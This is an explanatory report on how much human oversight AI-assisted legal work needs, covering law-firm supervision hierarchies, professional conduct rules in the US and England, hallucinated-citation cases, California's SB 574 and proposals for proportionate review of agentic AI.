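# How much oversight AI-assisted professional work needs, and who should provide it

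## How supervision works in a law firm, and what AI changes

Oversight of professional work is how a person or firm checks, directs and corrects it, whether people or artificial intelligence (AI) produced it. The professions already did this long before AI. Senior doctors review junior doctors' diagnoses, audit partners review their teams' files before signing an opinion on a company's accounts, and law firms pass a document through increasingly senior people until one of them signs it. AI systems can now write the first draft of many such documents, and sometimes later drafts too. Lawyers, firms and regulators disagree about how closely a person must check the result, who should check it, and who is responsible for a mistake that gets through.

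Supervision is oversight of one person's work by another who has authority over them. Verification is narrower and means checking an output against a source independent of the AI, as when a lawyer opens a cited case and reads it. In sign-off, a named professional adopts work as their own before anyone uses it. Accountability means having to answer for the work afterwards. A partner can sign off a document without verifying any of it and will still be accountable for it.

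### One brief, from first draft to filing

A brief is a written argument that a party files with a court. Suppose a company has sued a supplier for breach of contract, the supplier has asked the judge to dismiss the claim, and the company's lawyers have two weeks to reply.

A paralegal, who does legal work without being a qualified lawyer, collects the contract and the emails, puts events in order and checks that each reference to the evidence leads to the right page. In an English firm, a trainee solicitor, who is still qualifying, might do the same and attempt a first draft of the argument. The draft then goes to an associate, a qualified lawyer employed by the firm, who rewrites the argument and checks the legal sources it cites. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023, since revised to cover research up to July 2026) separates three questions about a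 source: whether it is relevant to the issue, what legal status it has in that legal system, and whether it supports the statement that cites it. The associate has to read each judgment because even a real one on the right subject may come from a court whose rulings do not bind this judge, or may support something narrower than the sentence in the brief.

The partner, usually an owner of the firm and the person in charge of the case, reads the finished draft to check other things, such as whether the argument serves what the client wants and whether it concedes a point that will hurt at trial. The partner may open the two or three cases most important to the argument, but seldom all thirty. The partner then signs the draft, and the firm files it.

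A firm checks less of a person's work the more it trusts them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, explains in its *Effective supervision* guidance that a trainee needs a higher proportion of their work checked than someone with a long record of doing similar work well. For standardised, low-risk work, a supervisor can check only a small sample, provided it includes work the junior did not bring forward. A check should cover the accuracy of the legal work, the client's needs, the firm's own policies, any ethical issues and the state of the file. One good practice that firms have described to the SRA is a ban on filing any court document without sign-off from a partner or senior solicitor. This makes filing an approval point, a step at which work stops until a named person has reviewed it.

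Senior people usually have both experience and authority, but a supervisor can have less experience than the person they supervise. In one of the SRA's invented examples, a solicitor three years into practice supervises a colleague who has twenty years' experience but is not an "authorised person", the term for someone licensed to do legal work that the law reserves to certain professionals. The solicitor keeps the responsibility and cannot hand it to the more experienced colleague.

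### The rules behind the hierarchy

In the United States, the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and each state adopts its own version. Three of the rules govern how the brief is handled.

Rule 5.1 concerns lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer* follows the model rule almost word for word. Partners, and others with comparable managerial authority, must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures "giving reasonable assurance" that all its lawyers follow the professional rules. A lawyer with direct authority over another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Under Rule 5.1, a lawyer is responsible for another's violation only if they ordered or knowingly ratified it, or if they are a partner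 or direct supervisor who learned of the conduct in time to avoid or limit the harm and failed to act. A partner who did not know about a violation may still have breached the rule by supervising badly. According to the official comments, a small firm of experienced lawyers can usually rely on informal supervision and periodic review, while a large one may need more elaborate measures.

The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* (1997) holds junior lawyers to the professional rules even when they act on someone else's orders. It protects them only when they follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. For example, if two clients' interests may conflict and the partner reasonably decides that they do not, the associate can rely on that decision. Where only one answer is reasonable, both lawyers are equally responsible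 for getting it right. Citing a case that nobody has opened seems unlikely to count as an arguable question, so an associate who does it on a partner's instruction probably gains little from the rule.

Rule 5.3 extends Rule 5.1's approach to people who are not lawyers, such as the paralegal. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) requires managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a nonlawyer's conduct is "compatible with the professional obligations of the lawyer". Under the comments, lawyers should take into account that such assistants "do not have legal training and are not subject to professional discipline". The rule also covers help from outside the firm, including a company that stores client documents online.

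Two paragraphs of the SRA's code of conduct set similar duties for English solicitors. Under paragraph 3.5, solicitors who supervise or manage others providing legal services must supervise client work effectively and remain "accountable for the work carried out through them". Paragraph 3.6 requires them to ensure that the people they manage are competent for their role and keep their professional knowledge and skills up to date, along with their understanding of their legal, ethical and regulatory obligations. Unlike the American rules, these paragraphs do not mention "reasonable efforts", and on their face they make a solicitor accountable for the work even if the solicitor did not know that anything was wrong.

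None of these provisions mentions AI, and regulators have so far addressed it in the material around them. In 2026, Colorado added a passage to the introductory part of its rules stating that the growing role of AI "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities" (Colorado Lawyer, *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*). The SRA's supervision guidance now has a short section on AI, under which AI-assisted work needs "appropriate human review" and an authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility. The SRA leaves firms to decide what counts as appropriate.

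### What AI systems now do in legal work

Most of the AI at issue is generative, meaning it uses patterns learned from data to produce new text on request. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which is plausible but false output, such as a case that does not exist. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a report to the trustees of the State Bar of California, also lists invented quotations and misstated rulings. The report covers agentic AI too, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little or no prompting between them. A chat tool might write a single paragraph at a lawyer's request, whereas an agent given the supplier's motion and the case file might look up the authorities, write a reply, criticise its own draft and revise it before anyone reads it.

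By late 2026, AI systems are used at almost every stage of preparing a brief. They find cases, answer legal questions, summarise evidence and draft arguments. Mohebbi and Brewer list agentic uses that include revising court pleadings over several rounds, preparing responses to the other side's evidence requests, and coordinating document review. Joanna Goodman, reporting for the *Law Society Gazette* in June 2026, found large firms building such tools into their ordinary systems. An executive at Legora, one of the main legal AI companies, told Goodman that agents can carry out legal workflows from end to end with lawyers overseeing them. Vendors have reasons to say this, but Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) reports that the ABA's task force on AI described the same shift, from summarising and extracting documents towards agents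 that handle complex tasks with little human help. One free system, Lavern, offers 67 specialist agents. Some debate the best approach to a case, another writes the documents, and the drafts go through ten rounds of automated verification before a human reviews them.

Much less is known about how often such systems make mistakes in firms' real work. Goodman notes that no reliable accuracy statistics exist, because the material is confidential.

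### How far AI resembles a junior colleague

Lawyers often describe AI to one another as a new kind of junior. *Human-in-the-loop*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, says AI is "in some respects" like a junior team member who can draft, summarise and spot issues, but whose work experienced practitioners must review. Ethics bodies in Florida and Texas have instead compared it to a nonlawyer assistant. The Texas committee warned of "many of the same perils" that come with "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants", as quoted in *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, a guide from the legal technology vendor Vaquill. The ABA's ethics committee did not adopt the comparison in its own opinion on generative AI.

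Comparing an AI system to a trainee describes the work accurately. Both can misread a judgment or miss the one that matters, so a more experienced person should give clear instructions and review the draft. The comparison is also practical, because firms already have reviewers and approval points. The worry that AI is beyond the reach of professional discipline is not entirely new either. Rule 5.3 has long covered helpers whom no bar authority can discipline, and its remedy is closer supervision.

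Still, a paralegal can lose her job. A partner can ask how she found a case, and she will be more careful after being caught in a mistake. An AI system has no licence, salary or reputation at stake. Rule 5.3 concerns a "person", and California's drafters have kept to that reading. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would require lawyers to instruct their human assistants in the proper use of AI, but would not treat the AI itself as an assistant. Mohebbi and Brewer instead place the oversight of AI systems under the lawyer's own duty of competence.

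A good track record is also a weaker reason to trust an AI tool than to trust an associate. An associate who has been right for three years will probably be right next week, but a vendor can replace the model behind an AI tool after a firm has come to trust it. The California guidance therefore expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, including when they use it for a new kind of task.

Mistakes are also harder to spot from the writing when AI produced it. A trainee who is out of their depth tends to leave gaps and hedge, which helps the associate see where to look, but AI output reads just as smoothly where it is wrong. In a post that Goodman quotes, David Howorth of Avvoka, a company that makes document-automation software, says that an invented case can be found once someone looks, whereas a real and plausible clause that is wrong for the deal looks like correct work. Omissions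 are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page shows where a missing authority should have been.

Speed may be the most awkward difference. If a brief cites thirty cases and each takes ten minutes to verify, checking them takes five hours, whoever wrote the draft. That is a modest addition to the three days a trainee might spend writing, but it is nearly all the time spent on a brief that an agent drafts in ten minutes. Drafting this fast also strains the span of supervision, which is the number of people or volume of work that one supervisor oversees. The SRA already warns, with human teams in mind, that too wide a span makes supervision infrequent and reactive. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, in the Daily Journal, argues that strict verification and supervision requirements would be hard to meet without giving up the efficiency that makes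 agents worth using.

Finally, a partner knows which juniors are working on a case but may not know where AI has been used. Goodman reports that in *Cork v Smith*, which came before an English court in May 2026, the lawyers responsible for an application did not know that a junior associate had used AI to prepare it.

### Four views of what should follow

One view is that whoever signs a document must check everything in it, however it was written. Others would vary the amount of checking with the risk of the task, the reliability of the tool and the competence of the person using it. A third group would build much of the supervision into the firm's processes, through approved tools, training, records and approval points, so that less depends on one person's reading. The most sceptical view is that a human reviewer may have no real control, because of the volume of output and automation bias,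 the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

These views lead to different instructions for the partner with the contract case, and which of them is right depends on four things about how the firm works. The first is whether the person who ran the AI, the associate who edited the draft and the partner who signed it each know which checks are theirs. The second is whether anyone senior reviews the brief, and whether that review catches errors the associate would miss. The training and qualifications of the person using the AI may also matter, if an experienced litigator notices a wrong case that a trainee would let pass. The stage at which AI is used may matter too, since an associate who has already worked out the argument and asks AI to criticise it is in a different position from one who starts with a finished draft.

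## The view that whoever signs must check everything

On this view, the partner in the contract case must open all thirty cited judgments before signing, even if a careful associate has already read them and nobody has used AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known dispute over AI in a court filing, one lawyer signed a brief that another had researched. A passenger was suing an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in the federal court hearing the case. Peter LoDuca, a colleague at the same firm, therefore signed the papers while Schwartz continued the research. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents, and the brief that LoDuca signed in March 2023 cited several decisions that did not exist.

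LoDuca had read the brief for style but had not looked up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of many years. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca filed extracts from the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. Castel accepted that lawyers could use a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules required them to ensure the accuracy of whatever they filed.

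The duty LoDuca broke was much older than ChatGPT. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that lawyers who sign a federal court paper cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner to check that it is sound. By signing, they assure the court that they have applied their own judgment to the paper.

### Why a court might want one rule for every signature

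A judge who cannot trust the citations in a brief has to look them up, which is work the lawyers should already have done. Opposing lawyers do not always check them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations in a brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read it again before filing. The court fined him $10,000. It awarded nothing to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. The court also said that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the lawyer responsible for it has not "personally read and verified".

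The word "personally" matters because people who check the same document tend to rely on one another. A trainee may expect the associate to catch any mistake, while the associate assumes the trainee took the case from a proper database and the partner assumes they both read it. If the signer cannot delegate her duty to check, at least one person cannot rely on the others. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, concludes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that a lawyer must be able to stand behind every word of a brief she signs.

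A uniform duty also means the court doesn't have to find out how a mistake arose. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, complained that a brief quoted words from a 1922 Supreme Court decision that the judges could not find in that decision or any other. The brief also attributed a line from a dissent to the majority opinion in a different case. On the same day an Arizona court struck out an apparently false quotation. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute*, an analysis for legal technology specialists, points out that neither court attributed the errors to AI. Under a rule that applied only to AI output, a judge would first have to establish whether the lawyer had used any. If the duty covers every citation, the lawyer has broken it whether or not AI was involved.

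Requiring signers to check everything also rules out excuses about the tool. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. If the amount of checking required depended on how reliable the lawyer reasonably believed a tool to be, each of those lawyers could argue that they had checked enough and cite the vendor's advertising as evidence.

Finally, a duty on the signer works even when a lawyer practises alone. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which a court or an opponent suspected or showed that AI had put errors into a lawyer's filing. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Many of these lawyers would have had no associate to edit the draft or partner to review it. The figures suggest that a rule designed for large, hierarchical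 firms would miss many of the lawyers who get into trouble. They do not show that small firms make such mistakes more often, since small firms also dominate the American profession.

Pfefferkorn's findings also point to a problem with the strict duty. The lawyers most likely to appear in the sample are often short of time and help, which draws them to AI but also makes it hard for them to find another five hours for reading.

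### What California's new law requires

California has put part of this view into statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, after no member of either house opposed it in the final votes. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 574*, reproduces the final text, chapter 858 of the 2026 statutes. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The State Bar's proposed rule comments are separate and still need the state supreme court's approval.

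**Delegation.** Under the statute, a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". That sentence has no exception for supervised delegation, and the statute does not define "the practice of law". Before the bill passed, Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer, objected that the rest of the law generally lets lawyers delegate work if they supervise it, according to ComplexDiscovery. She feared that the ban could cover research, drafting and messages to clients.

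A narrower reading seems more likely. The next sentence of the statute sets duties for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", so the legislature evidently expected lawyers to keep using it. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes a ban on "fully handing over core legal work". The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks AI can still help with research, drafting and the review of evidence while lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. Another firm, Farella Braun + Martel, expects little change in practice (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026). The hard case will be an agent that produces a finished brief before a lawyer looks at it. The courts will have to decide how much the lawyer must then do to make the judgment their own.

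Lawyers who use AI must take "reasonable steps" to verify its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct any errors. This duty also covers advice letters, contracts and internal summaries that no court will see. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so lawyers do not have to check everything. A related clause bars them from entering confidential information into an AI system unless access is limited to themselves and people they have authorised, who must be under a duty to keep it confidential.

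**Personal verification.** The strictest clause changes the section of California's civil procedure code that governs signatures. Under it, a paper filed in court must not contain any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Holland & Knight notes that the duty covers citations from any source, including an associate, a paralegal, a research service, an old brief or AI.

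The legislature changed this clause more than once. The bill originally used *Noland*'s phrase, "personally read and verified". By July its author, Senator Thomas Umberg, had agreed to require instead that the lawyer filing a document certify that they, or an attorney under their supervision, had read every case in it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) records that agreement, but the enacted text does not include the requirement. In August another committee deleted the word "read". The final version also says "an attorney responsible" instead of an earlier version's "the attorney", which may allow one of several lawyers on a case to do the checking for all of them.

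Dropping "read" may make less difference than it seems. Holland & Knight suggests that verifying a citation may mean confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. Confirming that it supports the point requires reading at least the relevant passage. The change probably spares a lawyer from reading a whole ninety-page judgment to support one routine point, but it is difficult to see how the lawyer in *Noland*, who only ran the brief through a second AI tool, could have *personally* verified anything.

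Firms need to know whether the signing lawyer can still rely on an associate's cite-checking. Farella Braun + Martel argued in May, when the bill still contained the word "read", that the signing lawyer could not hand this work to junior staff, and that clients might pay more as a result. ComplexDiscovery thinks this interpretation still holds after the later edits. In the contract case, if the partner is the only lawyer responsible for the filing, the partner would then have to spend five hours rechecking thirty citations that had already taken the associate five hours. If the associate is also responsible for submitting the brief, one check might be enough.

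The penalties are less rigid than the duty. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before the request can go to the court, and no penalty may exceed what is needed to deter a repeat. The firm normally shares responsibility with the lawyer. A court cannot fine a client for their lawyer's unverified citations, although this protection may be an accident of renumbering. The sentence that provides it used to protect clients from fines for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments, and as worded it no longer does.

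**Disclosure.** Lawyers must tell the court if they used generative AI for any document they submit. The statute does not prescribe wording for the disclosure, and ComplexDiscovery asks whether the duty follows a California lawyer into a federal court with its own AI rules. The argument for a uniform duty also weakens the case for disclosure, because if a signature guarantees every citation, whatever its source, the judge has little reason to ask about AI. And once most lawyers use AI for something in most documents, the notices will not help a judge decide which documents to examine more closely.

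Umberg told a committee that he had seen a citation to a nonexistent section of the California code. The new clause is well suited to that kind of error. But even California has adopted the strict duty only for citations. For everything else in a brief, the code keeps its older test, under which the signer certifies the facts and legal arguments after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances".

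### The SRA's warning, and how many cases there are

In England and Wales, the SRA has relied on its existing code of conduct. Its warning notice of 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), concerns false material in court documents and confidential information in AI tools. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. The SRA draws on the 2025 *Ayinde* judgment to say that reliance on AI would not be a suitable defence for citing false cases. Solicitors who supervise juniors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review, and anyone who disregards the notice risks disciplinary action.

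The SRA is strict about responsibility but leaves the method more open than California does. A solicitor who must "be assured" that a case is genuine could perhaps get that assurance from a competent colleague who has read it, whereas a California lawyer has to verify it personally. In its notice, the SRA also asks for "a proportionate, risk-based approach", which is closer to the view that oversight should vary with the task.

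The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. Some reports of AI errors came from senior judges, and some solicitors reported themselves. The SRA's ongoing investigations cover supervision and confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations, so the total is not a count of invented cases.

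The most widely used source on court decisions that deal with hallucinated material is a worldwide database that the French researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier it contained 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

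Charlotin's figures for new cases have begun to fall. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But some of the fall may disappear, because the counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow as more cases are found. The database has grown by about 1,620 cases since late December, while the 2026 figures add up to 1,390, so more than 200 of the additions are probably older cases that were found late.

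Not all the cases involve lawyers. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries in October 2025, 160 concerned people representing themselves and 114 concerned people with lawyers. Some entries rest on unconfirmed allegations that AI was to blame. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered", though it is hard to say what number would count as many. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-assisted research, or how many false citations went unnoticed.

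These counts are better evidence that checking is needed than that a strict rule works. American lawyers already had to answer for what they signed when *Mata* made the danger famous in 2023, yet about 90% of the 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025 came from 2025. The duty made it easy to assign fault, but it did not get those lawyers to look up the cases they cited. A more explicit rule might do better, especially with lawyers who thought that a colleague's check or a good tool was enough. If Charlotin is right about the recent fall, though, better tools have done more than warnings.

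### What "everything" means for 50,000 documents

Citations suit this view unusually well. A brief contains a limited number of them, and the lawyer can open each cited document and compare it with the sentence in the brief. Much of what AI produces is harder to check this way. Suppose the contract case continues, the supplier hands over 50,000 emails and invoices, and the company's lawyers ask an AI system to summarise what the documents show about late deliveries. At one minute per document, a lawyer would need more than 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them all, and would then no longer need the summary.

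Supporters of the strict duty do not seem to have addressed an example like this directly, but the rules they favour imply a reply. The signer must check everything the firm tells the court, which is much less than everything the AI has read. If the associate relies on the summary to write that the supplier knew about the delays by March, and the brief cites six emails as proof, the partner must read those six emails.

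SB 574 is largely consistent with this reply. Its verification clause covers "any citations" in a filed paper, which arguably includes citations of evidence as well as of legal authorities. The same section of the code does not apply to discovery papers, the requests and responses the two sides use to exchange evidence. The lawyers need only take reasonable steps for the summary itself.

The reply is good when the AI has made something up. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. A lawyer who looked for that testimony in the trial record would not have found it.

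But a summary can also mislead by leaving something out. If one of the 50,000 documents is an email in which the company's own manager agreed to later deliveries, and the AI system misses it, the brief won't cite it. The partner can open every document the brief does cite and still go into the hearing unaware of the email, which the supplier can use to defeat the claim. In its analysis of SB 574, the Assembly committee acknowledged that even when people screen out false results, AI tools can miss key information that a traditional human review would find.

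The usual way to look for omissions is to read a random sample. Suppose the system sets aside 45,000 documents as irrelevant, and a lawyer spends 25 hours reading 1,500 of them and finds none relevant. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size is the upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of relevant documents in the whole pile. Here that is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. This is a small share, but it amounts to 90 documents, and the manager's email could be one of them. Reading 6,000 documents and finding none relevant would lower the limit to about 22 documents, but it would take 100 hours.

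A duty to check everything doesn't help the partner choose a sample. That choice depends on how much money is at stake, how well the system has done on similar documents and how damaging a missed email could be. It is also unclear whether the ban on delegation permits this kind of review, since SB 574 does not specify whether AI document review counts as practising law. ComplexDiscovery advises firms to record a lawyer's judgment at each decision point in the review, which would at least show that a person had made the choices. The partner can still answer personally for the decision to read 1,500 documents instead of 6,000, but that means answering for whether the amount of checking was sensible.

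## The view that oversight should match the task, the tool and the person

Supporters of proportionate oversight think lawyers should decide how closely to check all AI-assisted work by judging the risk, as a lawyer does when choosing to read 1,500 documents instead of 6,000. Lawyers would check more closely when a mistake could do serious harm, when the AI system is unreliable or acts with little direction, and when the person using it is inexperienced. They would check less elsewhere because their time is limited. A lawyer who spends five hours verifying an internal list of dates can't spend that time on the client's settlement offer.

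The reasoning comes down to a comparison of costs. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check would find it, *H* is the harm the error would do and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour takes ten minutes to open a cited case, so that *C* is $50, and would notice nine false citations out of ten. If a false citation costs the firm $10,000, which was the fine in *Noland*, the check pays for itself when more than about one citation in 180 is false. If the mistake would lose the client a $500,000 claim, the check is worth making even when only one citation in 9,000 is false. But if the error is a wrong date in an internal note, and a colleague could put it right in fifteen minutes, *H* is only $75. A ten-minute check would then be worthwhile only if about three-quarters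 of the dates were wrong.

The figures are invented, but they show how much the sensible amount of checking can vary between two documents in the same case. A firm could reason correctly from such figures and still check too little if it counted only its own losses, because a false citation also wastes the time of the judge and the other side. That is a good reason for courts to impose a fixed rule on citations, even if lawyers use their own judgment about everything else.

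### The SRA's factors

The SRA has published a detailed list of what firms should weigh, although it had human workers in mind. The SRA (2026) issued the current version of its supervision guidance on 12 June, after the Court of Appeal ruled in *Mazur* that people not authorised to conduct litigation may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised person, who remains responsible. The new text includes the sentence "There is no single model of supervision." It also relaxes the older expectation that supervisors have clear oversight of live work at all key stages, and now expects this at key stages "where appropriate".

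Firms should consider eight factors under the SRA guidance. Four of them concern the work and the client:

- **Harm if the work is wrong.** The SRA gives the examples of imprisonment, deportation and other serious losses that are hard to put right afterwards.
- **Legal restrictions.** Some work, such as immigration advice, is open only to people with particular qualifications or authorisation.
- **Judgment.** Work that calls for a lot of judgment usually carries more risk of error than routine or administrative work.
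- **The client's circumstances.** A vulnerable client may be less able to notice a mistake or recover from it.

The others concern the people doing the work and the conditions they work in:

- **The worker's experience, competence and workload.** A good lawyer with too many cases may need as much help as a weaker one with few.
- **The supervisor's capacity.** A supervisor with a caseload of their own has less time for other people's.
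- **Location.** The worker and supervisor may share an office, work in different ones or work from home.
- **Other support.** This includes colleagues, written guidance, "tools or standardised processes".

The SRA does not weight the factors or explain how to combine them, but one of its hypothetical cases shows how a firm might do so. A solicitor runs a department that handles low-value injury claims from road accidents, and most of the staff are not authorised to conduct litigation. Those staff may draft letters instructing medical experts, using templates the solicitor controls, and may summarise the experts' reports. The solicitor personally decides whether each report is adequate and whether it helps or harms the claim. These tasks all belong to the same low-value claims, so the solicitor treats them differently mostly because of the judgment each one needs. A firm could divide the work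 the same way if AI wrote the letters and summaries.

Proportionate oversight can still be expensive. In another of the SRA's examples, junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work, some of it for legal aid clients, and the firm checks only a small sample because it considers reading every file unrealistic. The SRA would not accept this as effective supervision. A firm whose business depends on juniors doing high-risk work should pay for enough supervisors. The SRA would also reject having a solicitor with a full caseload look at the work of ten paralegals every few months. The same reasoning should apply to a firm that uses AI to produce ten times as many letters of advice. The firm chose the extra volume, and each letter is still just as important to the client who receives it.

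The list leaves a gap on AI because it treats tools only as a form of support, which suggests that a worker with good tools may need less supervision. That is true of software that warns a trainee about a deadline. But an AI system that writes a complete advice letter may increase the need for supervision, since it lets the trainee attempt work that they could not have drafted alone and may not be able to judge. In the guidance's short section on AI, the SRA asks firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice, but adds no factors for how reliable a system is or how freely it can act.

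The omission seems deliberate. In its August warning notice the SRA describes its approach as "outcomes-focused", meaning that it sets standards and leaves firms to decide how to meet them. Firms must be able to show what supervision they chose for each area of work and why. This record matters more under a proportionate standard than under a uniform one, where the only question is whether the lawyer checked everything. A lawyer who chose to check less has to show that the choice was reasonable, possibly years later and to someone who already knows about the mistake.

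### California's rule that autonomy calls for oversight

Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the more autonomy a system has, the more a lawyer must do to ensure "that professional judgment remains with the lawyer". The bar's ethics committee had last issued guidance in November 2023, before agents were common in legal work, and the state's supreme court had asked the bar to address agents.

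The committee gives two main reasons. First, an agent may decide which issues matter and in what order to tackle them, and so shape the strategy before the lawyer sees a draft. Second, mistakes can build on one another. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are never corrected, it will complete ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, and twenty steps about 67%. Real agents may do better, because many review their own work. They may also do worse, if an early misreading of the contract makes every later step wrong in the same way and the finished brief is still consistent.

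The committee wants supervision to increase with a system's access to information as well as its autonomy. A lawyer who pastes one paragraph into a chat tool controls what it receives, but an agent connected to the firm's email and document store can draw on every client's files and might carry information from one case into another. The committee would not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

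So far this is a sliding scale with a high minimum. Lawyers remain responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", however simple the system. They must do more when the system is more autonomous, but nothing in the guidance clearly allows them to read less when the risk is low. The committee accepts that a lawyer's obligations depend on the client, the case, the size of the firm and the tool. One passage also refers to outputs "used in providing legal services", so a lawyer can probably ignore drafts that an agent wrote and discarded. It is less clear whether a lawyer may rely on an AI summary of 500 routine invoices after checking twenty of them.

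The guidance also sets limits that apply regardless of risk. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for them on its own. The Florida Bar may go further. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion that says AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (pretrial questioning of witnesses under oath) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Read literally, that last restriction could cover much of the drafting that firms already give to AI.

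Fixed limits like these are compatible with a proportionate approach if the harm is hard to undo. A lawyer can correct a bad draft but cannot withdraw an offer the other side has accepted. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise contain separate guidelines on "consequential uses" of AI and on systems with authority to act.

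### All aspects or material aspects?

California's practical guidance is advice. The more contentious proposal concerns the official comments that help lawyers and disciplinary bodies interpret the state's professional rules. The State Bar's Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC) approved a first set of new comments in March 2026. A LawNext headline summarized that version as *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). COPRAC changed several of the comments in response to public criticism and released a second version in June.

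The June version, which the State Bar of California published for consultation, would require a lawyer who uses AI to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects of that use", including its inputs and outputs. The lawyer would also have to verify any legal authority cited to a client or another party. This would extend the duty to check citations beyond court filings to advice letters and letters between opposing lawyers.

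In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Jonathan Morris (2026) supports most of the package but objects to the phrase "all aspects". Morris, a partner at the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani who wrote in a personal capacity, points out that an agent may search several databases, sort documents, choose tools and change its plan many times before it produces anything for a lawyer to read. Read literally, the phrase might require the lawyer to reconstruct computing steps that nobody can usefully inspect. A lawyer might instead take it to mean only reading the final document carefully, which Morris thinks may be too little for a high-risk task that an agent has carried out largely alone.

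Morris would require judgment over the "material aspects" of AI use. These include the important inputs and outputs, and any important recommendation, decision or action by the system. The amount of review would be whatever is reasonable in light of:

- how important the task is
- how much autonomy and access the system has
- whether the lawyer can trace the information to a reliable source
- whether anyone outside the firm will receive the result or act on it
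- what is likely to happen if it is wrong.

This list adds much of what the SRA's leaves out, including the tool itself and traceability as a reason to adjust the amount of checking. If each entry in a medical chronology links to a page of the hospital records, a lawyer can check it in seconds. Without a link, the same entry might take ten minutes, and an overworked lawyer would be more likely to skip the check. Links therefore reduce *C* in the earlier formula, which makes more checking worthwhile.

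Morris rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" as general rules. Under Morris's proposal, lawyers would still have to check that the authorities they cite to clients or opponents are real. For court papers, they would take "reasonable steps" to ensure that no authority is invented, misstated or quoted out of context, whereas COPRAC's wording could amount to a guarantee.

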